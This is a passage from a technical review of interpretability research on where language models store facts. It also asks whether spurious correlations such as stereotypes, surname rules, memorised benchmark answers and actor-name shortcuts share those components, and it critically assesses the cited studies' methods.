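The sign of an activation can't be interpreted without the output vector. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both the up weights and the output vector leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged. An activation of −5 raises the score of "Dublin" if the output vector points away from "Dublin". The older method of interpreting a neuron by reading the inputs that activate it most therefore has to include inputs with the most negative activations as well as the most positive.

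The size of an activation can also be misleading because output vectors differ in length. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 6 and an output vector of length 0.5, while neuron B has an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 2. A adds a vector of length 3 to the residual stream and B adds one of length 4, although A's activation is three times as large. Even the longer vector may not affect the answer if it points in an unrelated direction.

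Gerstner and Schütze sorted gated neurons into six classes by the cosine between the output vector and each of the two sets of input weights. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. They treated directions with a cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as unrelated. In the table, "aligned" means either the same or the opposite direction, because the sign makes no difference for the gate.

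| Class | Up weights and output | Gate weights and output | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same | Aligned | Adds more of a direction it detects |
| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | Removes a direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Same | Unrelated | Strengthens a direction if the gate's condition holds |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Weakens a direction if the gate's condition holds |
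| Proportional change | Unrelated | Aligned | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the up value |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes a direction different from both inputs |

In Llama-3.2-3B, about three-quarters of the neurons wrote in directions orthogonal to those they detected. Of the rest, more than 80% were conditional enrichment neurons, which were especially common in the early to middle layers. In layers 7 to 11, up to half of all neurons wrote in a direction that they also detected. The few non-orthogonal neurons in late layers were often depletion or proportional change neurons.

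Most neurons had gate and up weights that were nearly perpendicular, but the two could still detect the same thing. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both are fairly close to (1, 1). If a neuron's gate direction is (1, 0) and its up direction is (0, 1), its activation is strongly positive only when both coordinates of the input are positive, a narrower condition than either one alone. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In OLMo-7B, they found a neuron whose gate and up weights both detect signs that "well" should come next, as it might after "Oh".

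The order of the classes differs from that in GPT-2, where previous researchers found depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers. A description of what GPT-2's neurons do at a given depth may therefore be wrong for Llama or Qwen, even if both kinds of model look up facts early.

However, a neuron's class does not show whether it stores a fact. A neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could count as an enrichment or an orthogonal output neuron, depending on how similar the two directions are inside the model. Gerstner and Schütze classified neurons by their weights and did not test how removing a class of neurons affects recall. They also chose their example neurons for being easy to interpret, all of which were in the last few layers.

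### Facts in mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts models. In these, most or all feed-forward layers consist of many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The layer adds up the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by a routing weight. A fact could therefore be stored in a particular expert, which would be a new kind of location, larger than a neuron but smaller than a layer.

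Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for experts involved in recalling specific facts in GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model has about 6,000 experts, 128 per layer, and uses eight per layer for each token. They asked the same factual question in up to 42 languages and compared the routing in languages where the model answered correctly with the routing in those where it answered incorrectly. They excluded experts that were highly active on many questions, subtracted each language's average routing, and kept at most 25 experts per question.

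They then switched off the selected experts, about 20 per question in GLM and 17 in Qwen. As a result, 48.0% of the previously correct answers became wrong in GLM and 35.5% in Qwen. When they instead switched off the experts selected for a different question, only about 7% became wrong in either model. The selected experts therefore matter for the particular question, not just for factual questions in general.

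Tracing a fact to particular experts still leaves many parameters to search. Assuming equal-sized experts, 17 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B have nearly 80 million parameters, enough to store about 16 million ten-bit facts at two bits per parameter. The experts for a question were also spread fairly evenly over the layers searched, so these models give little support to the idea that facts are stored in one narrow band of layers. But the search left out roughly the first and last six layers, so it would have missed most early entity cells.

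Bandarkar and colleagues caution that the selected experts may help to retrieve a fact without storing it. The routing data included tokens from both the question and the model's answer, so some experts may have been selected because they process the correct answer once the model has written it. The method also works only for facts that a model knows in some languages and not in others. When a model answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages, switching off the experts did much less damage, possibly because the model could retrieve well-known facts in several ways.

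*Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that mixture-of-experts models spread knowledge more widely. It compares one such model, OLMoE, with OLMo-7B, a dense model (one that uses the whole feed-forward layer for every token). The 906 test items covered facts, word knowledge, and stereotyped associations such as those between occupations and gender. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's ten most probable tokens.

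Masking the top 1% of feed-forward neurons lowered recall by about 35% in OLMoE and about 96% in OLMo. Masking the ten most important attention heads lowered it by less than 10% in OLMoE and about 50% in OLMo, even though ten heads are a larger share of OLMoE's 256 than of OLMo's 1,024. However, OLMoE had trained on twice as many tokens and a different mixture of text. It also uses only eight of the 64 experts in a layer at a time, so many of the masked neurons may have been idle on any one prompt.

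Masking whole experts can do much more damage. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that blocking the ten most important experts in OLMoE cut a score based on how highly the model ranks the right answer by 76% on geography questions. Ten OLMoE experts contain 10,240 neurons, almost exactly as many as the top 1% that Wang and colleagues masked. The two studies used different questions and scores, but the contrast suggests that how robust a model looks depends heavily on which neurons one masks.

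In Qwen1.5-MoE, the same test lowered the score by 43%. This model has shared experts, which process every token, as well as routed ones. With only the shared experts, the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens 3% of the time, and with only the top routed expert it never was. Using both raised the figure to 82%, close to the normal 85%. Li and colleagues take this to mean that shared experts do general work, such as recognising a country, and routed experts add the specific fact. The experiment shows that the model needs both kinds of expert, but it doesn't establish what each contributes.

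Li and colleagues also compared these models with dense ones by scoring how much each feed-forward neuron's output directly raises the answer's probability. In all six models, three of each kind, the score peaked between 78% and 90% of the way through the layers. Because the score favours direct effects on the output, it would likely peak late even if the model had retrieved information about the subject much earlier.

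Knowledge is not cleanly divided among experts by subject area either. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of six models by the size of their contribution to processing mathematics, medicine, code and other kinds of text. They calculated this by multiplying each neuron's activation by its expert's routing weight and the length of the neuron's output vector. Among the top 6.25% of neurons, two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74%, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. The neurons for one domain were concentrated in a minority of experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other domains.

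The format of the text also affected which neurons Zhou and colleagues identified. Within the same domain, the neurons for multiple-choice questions and those for text generation overlapped by only about 35% on average, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. These neurons are for whole domains, not single facts, but the result resembles the finding that OLMo-2-7B can depend on different components to recall the same fact in different question formats.

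## The case that spurious correlations sit where facts sit

Training gives a language model no sign of which associations in its text are true. At each position, training adjusts the score of every token i in proportion to

yᵢ − Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the probability that the model gave the token, and yᵢ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. If a model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.3 after "The capital of Ireland is", the score of "Dublin" gets an upward push of 0.7. A stereotyped trait that follows the name of a social group gets the same push if the model gave it the same probability. So if feed-forward layers store the link from "Ireland" to "Dublin", we would expect them to store the link from the group to the trait as well.

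A shared training signal doesn't prove that spurious correlations and facts are stored in the same place, because that signal also produces grammar, arithmetic and attention heads that copy words, which don't all depend on the same components. The argument for shared storage is strongest for spurious correlations that link a name to an attribute, as fact triples do.

### False answers that look like known facts

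Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, built correlations of this kind into training text. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and linked surnames to particular attributes. They set a person's attribute by surname with probability ρ and otherwise drew it at random from all possible values. They trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of half the people.

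A model would learn the surname rule because one stored link between a surname and a city helps predict the birth city of everyone with that surname, while a fact about an individual helps with only one person. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities and ρ is 0.9. Without any information about a person, the uncertainty about their birth city is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The city linked to their surname is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1/100 = 0.901, which leaves about 1.1 bits. The link therefore supplies about 5.5 bits for each person with that surname.

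The team tested whether hallucination detectors could tell answers about people in the training data from answers about strangers, created by changing a known person's middle name. The detectors included measures of the model's uncertainty and probes trained on its internal vectors. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9. At 0.9, the models usually gave strangers the attribute that went with their surname. The detectors also failed when the team further trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on the invented biographies.

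Training the models to answer "I don't know" did not solve the problem. As ρ rose, models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters refused fewer questions about people they had not learned about and wrongly refused more about people they had. Larger models did no better.

The probes' failure is consistent with facts and spurious correlations being stored in the same place, but there is a simpler explanation. At ρ = 0.9, about nine in ten known people were born where their surname suggests, so the model can answer correctly about them using the surname rule alone, without storing their individual birth cities. A right answer about a known person and a wrong answer about a stranger may then come from the same association, leaving little difference for a probe to detect. Wang and colleagues did not look for the neurons or layers involved.

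They also proved a related result for kernel regression, a simpler learning method that approximates very wide neural networks. In part of their input space, 99% of examples have the label +1 and 1% have −1, so the best prediction there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A learner that generalises well approaches this value for inputs it has never seen, so no confidence threshold below 0.98 can separate those inputs from training examples. A learner that memorised every example separately could distinguish the two, but it would hardly generalise.

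To look for the same effect in GPT-5 and three open models, the researchers used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one

The models were more confident and consistent when the overlap was high, which is partly expected because true answers also tend to appear alongside the subject. More telling, the detectors got worse as overlap rose, and most did little better than chance in the highest group.

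In one example, a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one. Even Adve's name overlaps more with the wrong society (0.0006 against 0.0002). Associating computer scientists with the Association for Computing Machinery would help with many questions about them, but here it led to the wrong answer.

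### Stereotype neurons

If models store stereotypes as they store facts, the method that finds knowledge neurons should also find neurons for stereotypes. *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) adapted integrated gradients for this purpose. Instead of scoring a neuron's effect on the probability of one answer, it scored the effect on the gap between two answers, such as

P("women") − P("men")

for the blank in "___ are always too sensitive about things". A neuron that raises both probabilities equally scores zero, so the method ignores neurons that merely help to fill the blank with a suitable noun. In BERT, suppressing fewer than four neurons on average was enough to reduce most kinds of bias, with ethnicity the exception. Different wordings of one stereotype led to nearly the same neurons, while different stereotypes shared almost none.

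*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (Voria, Openja and colleagues, 2026) kept closer to the original knowledge-neuron method. The researchers used GPT-4o mini and manual checks to turn CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of stereotyped sentences, into 1,018 triples, such as (young people, lack, work ethic), across nine categories, including age, gender, religion and disability. GPT-4o mini then wrote ten prompts for each triple with the group left blank.

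Stereotypes look much like facts in how many neurons each one has, how few of those neurons are shared, and which layers they are in. Voria and colleagues used the method on four versions of BERT and found an average of 1.28 to 2.49 neurons per stereotype. Two different stereotypes shared at most 0.34 neurons on average. Dai and colleagues had found about four neurons per fact, and facts with different relations shared almost none. Voria and colleagues also report that the stereotype neurons were distributed over the layers in a similar way to the fact neurons.

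The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method's thresholds and its focus on the blank could produce much of it. Also, Dai and colleagues hid the object of a fact ("Dublin"), while Voria and colleagues hid the subject ("young people"). The neurons Voria and colleagues found therefore affect whether BERT names a group when given a trait. BERT may store the link from the group to the trait separately, as it seems to do with reversed facts.

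The researchers then set the neurons for a whole category to zero, about 13 to 18 at a time, and measured the change in perplexity. For a single blank, perplexity is one divided by the probability of the expected answer, so it rises from 10 to 20 if the probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05. They used prompts from the other eight categories as controls.

| Model | Neurons per stereotype | Perplexity increase ratio, targeted category | Perplexity increase ratio, other categories |
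|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, cased | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.30 |
| BERT-base, uncased | 2.05 | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| BERT-large, cased | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| BERT-large, uncased | 1.28 | 1.75 | 1.42 |

Voria and colleagues conclude that suppression selectively affects the targeted stereotypes. Their results only partly support this. In BERT-base uncased, where suppression had the largest effect, perplexity rose almost as much for the other categories as for the targeted one. The gap is wider in BERT-base cased. They tested whether perplexity on the targeted prompts changed significantly after suppression, but not whether it rose more on those prompts than on the controls.

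It is also unclear what the ratios mean. Voria and colleagues describe them as increases of about 70% to 130%, which would make 2.34 the new perplexity divided by the old one. On that reading, a version of BERT fine-tuned for sentiment analysis would show a slight fall on targeted prompts, where its ratio is 0.97. But their test statistic is the highest possible for 81 comparisons (nine models times nine categories), which implies that perplexity rose in every one. The ratios may therefore be the increase divided by the old value, so that 2.34 means a rise of 234%. In that case, suppression in BERT-base uncased was hardly selective, because it cut the probability of the expected answer to roughly 30% of its old value for targeted stereotypes and 33% for the others.

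One correlation seems to support the method. Neurons that recurred across different wordings of a stereotype tended to do less damage to the control prompts (a correlation of −0.538). Voria and colleagues misread this as showing that less overlap goes with less damage. The correlation may also reflect differences between models, because most of the fine-tuned versions had both more overlap and lower ratios than the original models.

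All the control prompts were stereotypes, so even perfect selectivity would not have shown whether stereotypes and facts share neurons. Voria and colleagues did not measure the overlap between stereotype neurons and fact neurons, and left the link between the two to future work. The comparison would not need a new method, since both teams studied BERT-base.

### Stereotype neurons in newer models

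Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the probability-gap method to three models with gated feed-forward layers. They selected the 500 highest-scoring neurons, roughly 0.1% of the total, and set them to zero. They then measured bias with questions that do not give enough information to choose between two people, where the right answer is "unknown":

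bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

The share is out of the answers that name one of the two people. The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice tests of general knowledge in four languages.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Knowledge score before | Knowledge score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
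| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

We would expect this loss of knowledge if stereotypes and facts shared neurons, and Llama had the largest falls in both bias and knowledge. But general damage to the model would produce the same pattern. A model that picks answers at random names the stereotyped person half the time, which gives a bias score of 0. After suppression, Llama scored 0.00 in Filipino and −0.01 in German, so it may have lost the stereotypes or it may have been guessing. Gamboa and colleagues did not report the effect of removing 500 random neurons or compare their list with neurons for facts.

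Most of the selected neurons in Llama were in the last two of its 32 layers. Different kinds of bias also shared far more neurons than in BERT, with overlaps between 11.4% and 80.8% across the three models. Gamboa and colleagues think biases about gender, nationality and class may be central to how the models represent bias in general. Alternatively, many of these neurons may help to produce an answer of any kind. Balogh similarly found that the attribution method selected largely the same neurons for unrelated facts in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

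D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, got a negative result in GPT-2 Small. He selected the 100 feed-forward units that responded most strongly to stereotyped words relative to other words. Setting any one of them to zero changed the likelihood of a stereotyped completion by at most 0.38%. However, his units were the 768 dimensions of each layer's output, not its 3,072 neurons. Each dimension mixes contributions from many neurons, so the experiment does not directly test for stereotype neurons.

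### Stereotypes in the early layers

Studies that patch activations place stereotypes much earlier in the model. *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) applied causal tracing to sentences about occupations in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It found that feed-forward layers near the bottom of the model were important at the last token of the occupation, and attention layers near the top were important at the last token of the prompt. Severing the feed-forward layers removed the effect of the vectors in the bottom layers but changed the effect of those higher up very little. Meng and colleagues had found the same pattern for facts, with the subject's name in place of the occupation.

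Two other studies also found evidence of social bias in the early feed-forward layers. *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) patched activations between sentences about stereotypically male and female professions in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Patching lower-layer feed-forward activations at the profession often reversed which gender the model preferred. *BiasEdit* (2025) traced gender bias in GPT-2 Medium and found that feed-forward layers mattered much more than attention in layers 0 to 5. For race bias, this range extended to layer 10.

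Attribution at the answer finds late neurons for both facts and stereotypes, and tracing finds early layers at the subject for both. A shared store would explain this, but the results would also match if each method tended to pick out the same place regardless of what it was used to locate.

Patching also replaces more than the stereotype. The feed-forward output at "nurse" may include the association with women and the facts that nurses work in hospitals and care for patients. Copying in the output for "mechanic" replaces all of these. The result shows that the gender association passes through these layers, but not whether it can be separated from the facts about nursing.

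### Memorised test answers in Qwen2.5-Math

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding answers that a program can check. Earlier work found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on some mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were spurious, for example random or given for wrong answers. A likely explanation was that the model had seen the test questions and their answers in pretraining, which is known as contamination. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find the components that let the retrained model use those memorised answers.

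Yan and colleagues first looked for signs of memorisation by giving models only the beginning of each test question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could often complete questions from MATH-500 and answer them, while LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B could not. During training with spurious rewards, Qwen's perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell, although its perplexity on the full text rose. Both rose in LLaMA and OLMo. On LiveMathBench, which they used as an uncontaminated benchmark, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

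The researchers treated a question as leaked if Qwen got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. This definition is imperfect because a model can also improve by learning to format its answers or by luck. In later tests, the original model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, although by definition it should have failed them all. Yan and colleagues attribute this score to contamination that the model could already use before the extra training. The model may instead have been able to solve many of the questions but failed them by chance the first time.

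In a patching experiment, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the retrained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy this restored. Feed-forward activations restored much more than attention activations did. Recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. They therefore call layers 18 to 20 the "functional anchor", which they say triggers recall of the memorised answer. But recovery was also high in earlier layers, and layers 18 to 20 stand out mainly because they come just before the drop.

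**Gate, up and down weights.** To see what each part of a feed-forward layer contributes, the researchers disabled one matrix at a time. They replaced every entry of the gate matrix with the matrix's average, so that all neurons received the same gate value and the gate could no longer select among them. They did the same to the up matrix, and replaced the down matrix with random numbers of the same overall size. They measured the effect with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two probability distributions over the vocabulary, q and P:

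JSD = ½ KL(q ‖ M) + ½ KL(P ‖ M), with M = (q + P)/2

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Let q be the logit lens reading at a layer and P the model's final output. JSD is 0 when q and P are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no tokens in common.

For the gate and up matrices, the divergence peaked at layers 21 and 22 and then declined. For the down matrix, it stayed high in later layers. In LLaMA, it kept rising for all three matrices. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 21 and 22 are "structural adapters", which training changed so that the rest of the model could use the recalled answer. However, their test disables matrices in the retrained model, so it measures how much the model's predictions depend on these layers, not how much training changed them. Comparing the weights before and after training would measure that change more directly.

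**Resetting layers.** The team then put the original feed-forward weights back into some layers of the retrained model.

| Feed-forward weights | Leaked MATH-500 questions | Leaked MinervaMath questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78% | 50% |
| Retrained model | 98% | 88% |
| Retrained, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Retrained, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on another benchmark, MinervaMath, so these layers account for much of the gain but not all of it. The published percentages are all even numbers, which suggests samples of 50 questions. If so, the 12-point drop on MATH-500 is a difference of six questions.

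Neither group of layers restored the gain alone. When the researchers kept the retrained weights only in layers 18 to 20 and reset all the others, accuracy on MinervaMath was 42%. It was 32% with only layers 21 and 22 kept and 46% with both groups, all below the original model's 50%. On MATH-500, keeping only layers 21 and 22 gave 80%, about the same as the original model. The improvement therefore depends on changes elsewhere in the network, or on many layers changing together.

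Resetting layers hardly affected questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after the training. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that genuine reasoning doesn't depend on layers 18 to 20. But the original model could already answer these questions, so we would expect restoring some of its weights to do little harm.

The resets also provide little evidence about where the answers are stored. If Qwen memorised them in pretraining, the original weights already contain them, so restoring those weights does not delete the answers. The experiment shows where the extra training made the answers easier to use. Yan and colleagues at one point call layers 18 to 20 the primary storage for memorised knowledge, but elsewhere they prefer to call them a trigger for retrieval, which fits their results better.

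### Watching and steering the recall

Yan and colleagues used the logit lens to follow one leaked question through the layers. It asks for the sum of the two bounds on x when −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8, and the answer is 4. In a run that answered correctly, a signal appeared in the feed-forward layer at layer 19, weakened at layers 21 and 22, and became a strong push towards "4" at layer 23. In a run that wrongly answered 3, layers 23 to 25 still pushed towards "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker. They conclude that later feed-forward layers keep supplying the memorised answer and that the earlier signal determines whether the model outputs it.

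The example does not clearly show recall. In the successful run, the model correctly worked out the bounds as −1 and 5 and added them, so "4" could have come from the calculation. The failed run also contains a 4, in the intermediate step −2 < x − 1 < 4. A better example would be a question the model answers correctly without any working that leads to the answer.

The team also tried to control recall by steering ten neurons per layer. They chose neurons that were strongly active and whose output vectors promoted tokens in the correct answer. Turning down the neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. Steering had no consistent effect on uncontaminated questions.

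These effects are small, and a wider test makes it less certain that they are specific to layer 18. When the researchers steered each of the model's 28 layers at several strengths, accuracy varied by ten points or more even within the first few layers. Scores in that test changed in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests it used 40 questions, so much of the variation may be noise.

A more selective intervention worked better. It halved the activations of 50 neurons in layer 19, but only when a probe at that layer classified a question as leaked. The probe flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, and the model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers, so it still answered most of the flagged questions correctly. On four newer benchmarks, the probe flagged only 3 of 330 questions and accuracy changed by at most one point, so the intervention left the model's other abilities largely intact.

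### What the control models add

LLaMA is a useful control because it went through the same training but gained little accuracy. Patching its activations recovered almost no accuracy, so the procedure does not produce the Qwen pattern in every model. But LLaMA had little gain to recover, so the comparison can't show where it would store memorised answers if it had any.

*Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) compares contaminated and uncontaminated versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Patching 5,000 neurons (1.4% of the total in Llama2-7B and 1.1% in Mistral-7B) lowered the contaminated models' accuracy to roughly that of the uncontaminated ones, which changed very little when patched. Once 20,000 neurons were patched, both versions began to lose accuracy. Recall of test answers, like recall of facts, thus seems to depend on a small share of the neurons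 in these models, though on far more than the handful that Dai and colleagues reported for a single fact.

The evidence within the Qwen family is mixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, resetting layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5% to 2.6%, a much larger effect than in the 7B model. Qwen3-8B also showed signs of contamination, but patching it did not produce the same pattern, and the peak for its gate and up matrices came at layer 33. Yan and colleagues limit their claim about layers 18 to 20 to Qwen2.5 models that show clear signs of leakage.

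### A stored fact used as a shortcut

A memorised answer can be both a fact and a shortcut. The answer to the question about −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 is 4, and a model can store that fact as it stores the capital of Ireland. It becomes a shortcut when the model is supposed to solve the problem, because the model can then predict the answer from the wording without reasoning. Changing the 8 to a 10 makes the right answer 5, but a model that relies on the wording may still answer 4. The stored association is the same whether the model uses it as a fact or as a shortcut, so its location could not distinguish the two uses.

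Yan and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a shortcut can depend on feed-forward recall, but the shortcut they studied is itself the recall of a fact. They did not compare the layers involved with those that Qwen uses for ordinary facts, such as capitals. A surname that suggests a birth city is a less clear case. Like a fact, it links a name to an attribute, but the model learns the link from many people and applies it to people it has not seen before, while a memorised answer belongs to one question. Stereotypes are similar, as is an actor's name that predicts a film rating.

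The case applies much less to shortcuts that don't involve recalling anything about a subject, such as word overlap. In another example from *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang and colleagues linked the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about. As this link became stronger, most hallucination detectors got worse, as they had with surnames. But the cue was in the phrasing of the question, so a lookup at the person's name could not have supplied it.

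## The case that spurious correlations are spread more widely

A shortcut requires a model to store an association and give it more weight than better evidence, such as the rest of a film review. That weighting could happen in attention heads or in the final output weights, so a shortcut may depend on much more of the network than the feed-forward layers. The evidence for this view comes from a detailed study of actors' names in GPT-2, some work on newer language models, and a larger body of research on image classifiers.

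### An actor's name in a film review

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) created a spurious correlation between actors' names and film ratings in training data. They shortened film reviews to two sentences, inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, and fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer "A" for negative and "B" for positive. They chose the actors arbitrarily. In one of four pairs, Morgan Freeman was the "good" actor and Adam Sandler the "bad" one.

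Each name appeared in roughly 72 of the 24,862 training reviews (about 0.3%). The table shows test accuracy averaged over the four pairs.

| Review | Original name | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

The wrong name lowered accuracy by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 on negative ones, or 33.1 on average. The effect varied a lot between actors. Accuracy on negative reviews was 55.9% with Morgan Freeman's name and 15.7% with Meryl Streep's. When each name appeared in 1% of the training reviews, accuracy on negative reviews with the good actor's name fell to between 1% and 7%. Even when names appeared in only 0.1% of reviews, and a fifth of those reviews contradicted the pattern, the wrong name lowered accuracy by 4 points.

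### From the name to the label

To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, a version of activation patching that controls which parts of the model a change can reach. They ran the model on a positive review with the bad actor's name, then on the same review with a random name of the same length, and saved the activations from the second run. In a third run, they restored the bad actor's name but replaced one component's output with the saved one, and passed the replacement only to a chosen part of the model. They measured how much this changed the score of "A" minus the score of "B". If this difference is 2 with the bad actor's name and 0.5 after the replacement, the component contributed 1.5 to the shortcut.

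They first let the replacement reach only the final output. A few attention heads near the end of the model had large effects, chiefly head 11.2 (head 2 in layer 11, the last layer) and to a lesser degree heads 10.10 and 10.6. No feed-forward layer had a significant direct effect. Head 11.2 attended more to the actor's name than to a random name, and its output favoured one label more strongly. The researchers call these heads label heads.

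They then let replacements reach the output only through the label heads. Here the feed-forward layers mattered most, especially the first one, although many later ones also contributed. The result was nearly the same whether the replacement changed the information the heads copied or how much attention they gave each position.

To measure how much of the effect this circuit explains, the researchers gave the model a random name and copied in the bad actor's activations only along the path from the first feed-forward layer to the label heads and on to the output. In positive reviews, the bad actor's name normally lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and copying the path alone lowered it by 11.0. In negative reviews, the name raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and copying the path raised it by 11.4. By their calculation, the circuit reproduced 57% of the effect in positive reviews and 69% in negative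 ones. The rest must come from other parts of the model, and the later feed-forward layers are obvious candidates.

With the label heads ablated, a wrong name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point. Almost all of the remaining drop came from negative reviews with the good actor's name, where accuracy was still 11 points below normal. The ablation removed the correlation fairly cleanly, but the researchers tested only review classification and did not check whether the model lost anything else, such as knowledge of the actors' films.

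The strongest heads varied more across actor pairs than the general pattern did. Head 11.2 was among the three strongest for three of the actor pairs, but for Freeman and Sandler the strongest heads in positive reviews were 10.10, 10.0 and 11.6. Anyone who wanted to remove another shortcut this way would have to search again for the relevant heads.

Rarer names also seemed to involve more components. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that the model develops dedicated components for a shortcut only when the shortcut appears often in the training data. Noise could also have made the effect of rare names look diffuse. When a name appeared in only 0.03% of the training reviews, it hardly changed accuracy for most of the actor pairs, so there was little effect to locate.

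### How closely this resembles factual recall

The actor-name circuit looks much like the three-step account of factual recall.

| Step | Recalling a fact | Using an actor's name |
|---|---|---|
| At the name | Early feed-forward layers add attributes of the subject | The first feed-forward layer, helped by later ones, adds information that the label heads use |
| What the prompt asks for | Attention passes the relation to the last token | Every prompt asks for a label, and the researchers did not trace this step |
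| At the last token | Attention heads extract the attribute that fits the relation | The label heads push towards "A" or "B" |

GPT-2 XL also extracts facts mainly through attention, so the lack of a direct feed-forward effect doesn't set this shortcut apart from them. Any argument from the actor's name that shortcuts reach beyond feed-forward layers would apply equally to facts such as the capital of Ireland.

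The actor shortcut seems to need less enrichment of the name than facts do. In GPT-2 XL, facts depended on feed-forward outputs across many early layers, while a single layer supplies much of the actor shortcut. This may be because the classifier only has to choose between two labels. The first feed-forward layer comes after just one attention layer, so it may do little more than help identify the name.

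That leaves open where the link from the name to the label is stored. The feed-forward layer may already write something like "negative" at the actor's name, and the label heads then copy it. Or the layer may write only who the actor is, and the heads' weights then turn that into a label. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads can contain such links for facts. If the link is in the heads, a researcher could remove it without changing whatever the feed-forward layers store about the actor.

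Path patching can't distinguish these possibilities, because it moves activations and not weights. Swapping weights, as Nief and colleagues did for invented films, would be a better test. One could put only the fine-tuned feed-forward weights into the original GPT-2, then only the fine-tuned attention weights, and see which swap reproduces the shortcut. The original model would be a natural control, since it was never trained on the inserted names paired with labels.

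Work on image models hints that attention can encode spurious correlations. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) studied a model that matches images with text, using photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. It reports attention states that encode the association between the background and the type of bird, not just the background. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) reduced reliance on this association by zeroing the direct effects of attention heads that specialise in particular properties.

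### Shortcuts that don't start from a name

Names are an easy case because the cue is in one place in the text. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, tested cues that are spread across a text, including formal or casual language and the styles of Shakespeare and Hemingway. They trained BERT to classify emotions in text where formality correlated with certain labels. It scored 89% when the correlation held in the test data and 30% when they reversed it. A lookup at one token can't explain this, since formality shows in the wording of a whole sentence. The study didn't examine the model's internals, so how BERT combines these signs is unknown.

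Late attention heads are also involved in a shortcut that six newer models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, learned in pretraining. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". The models favoured the right answer in 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction at least 95% of the time, so the models were processing "not", but something was outweighing its effect.

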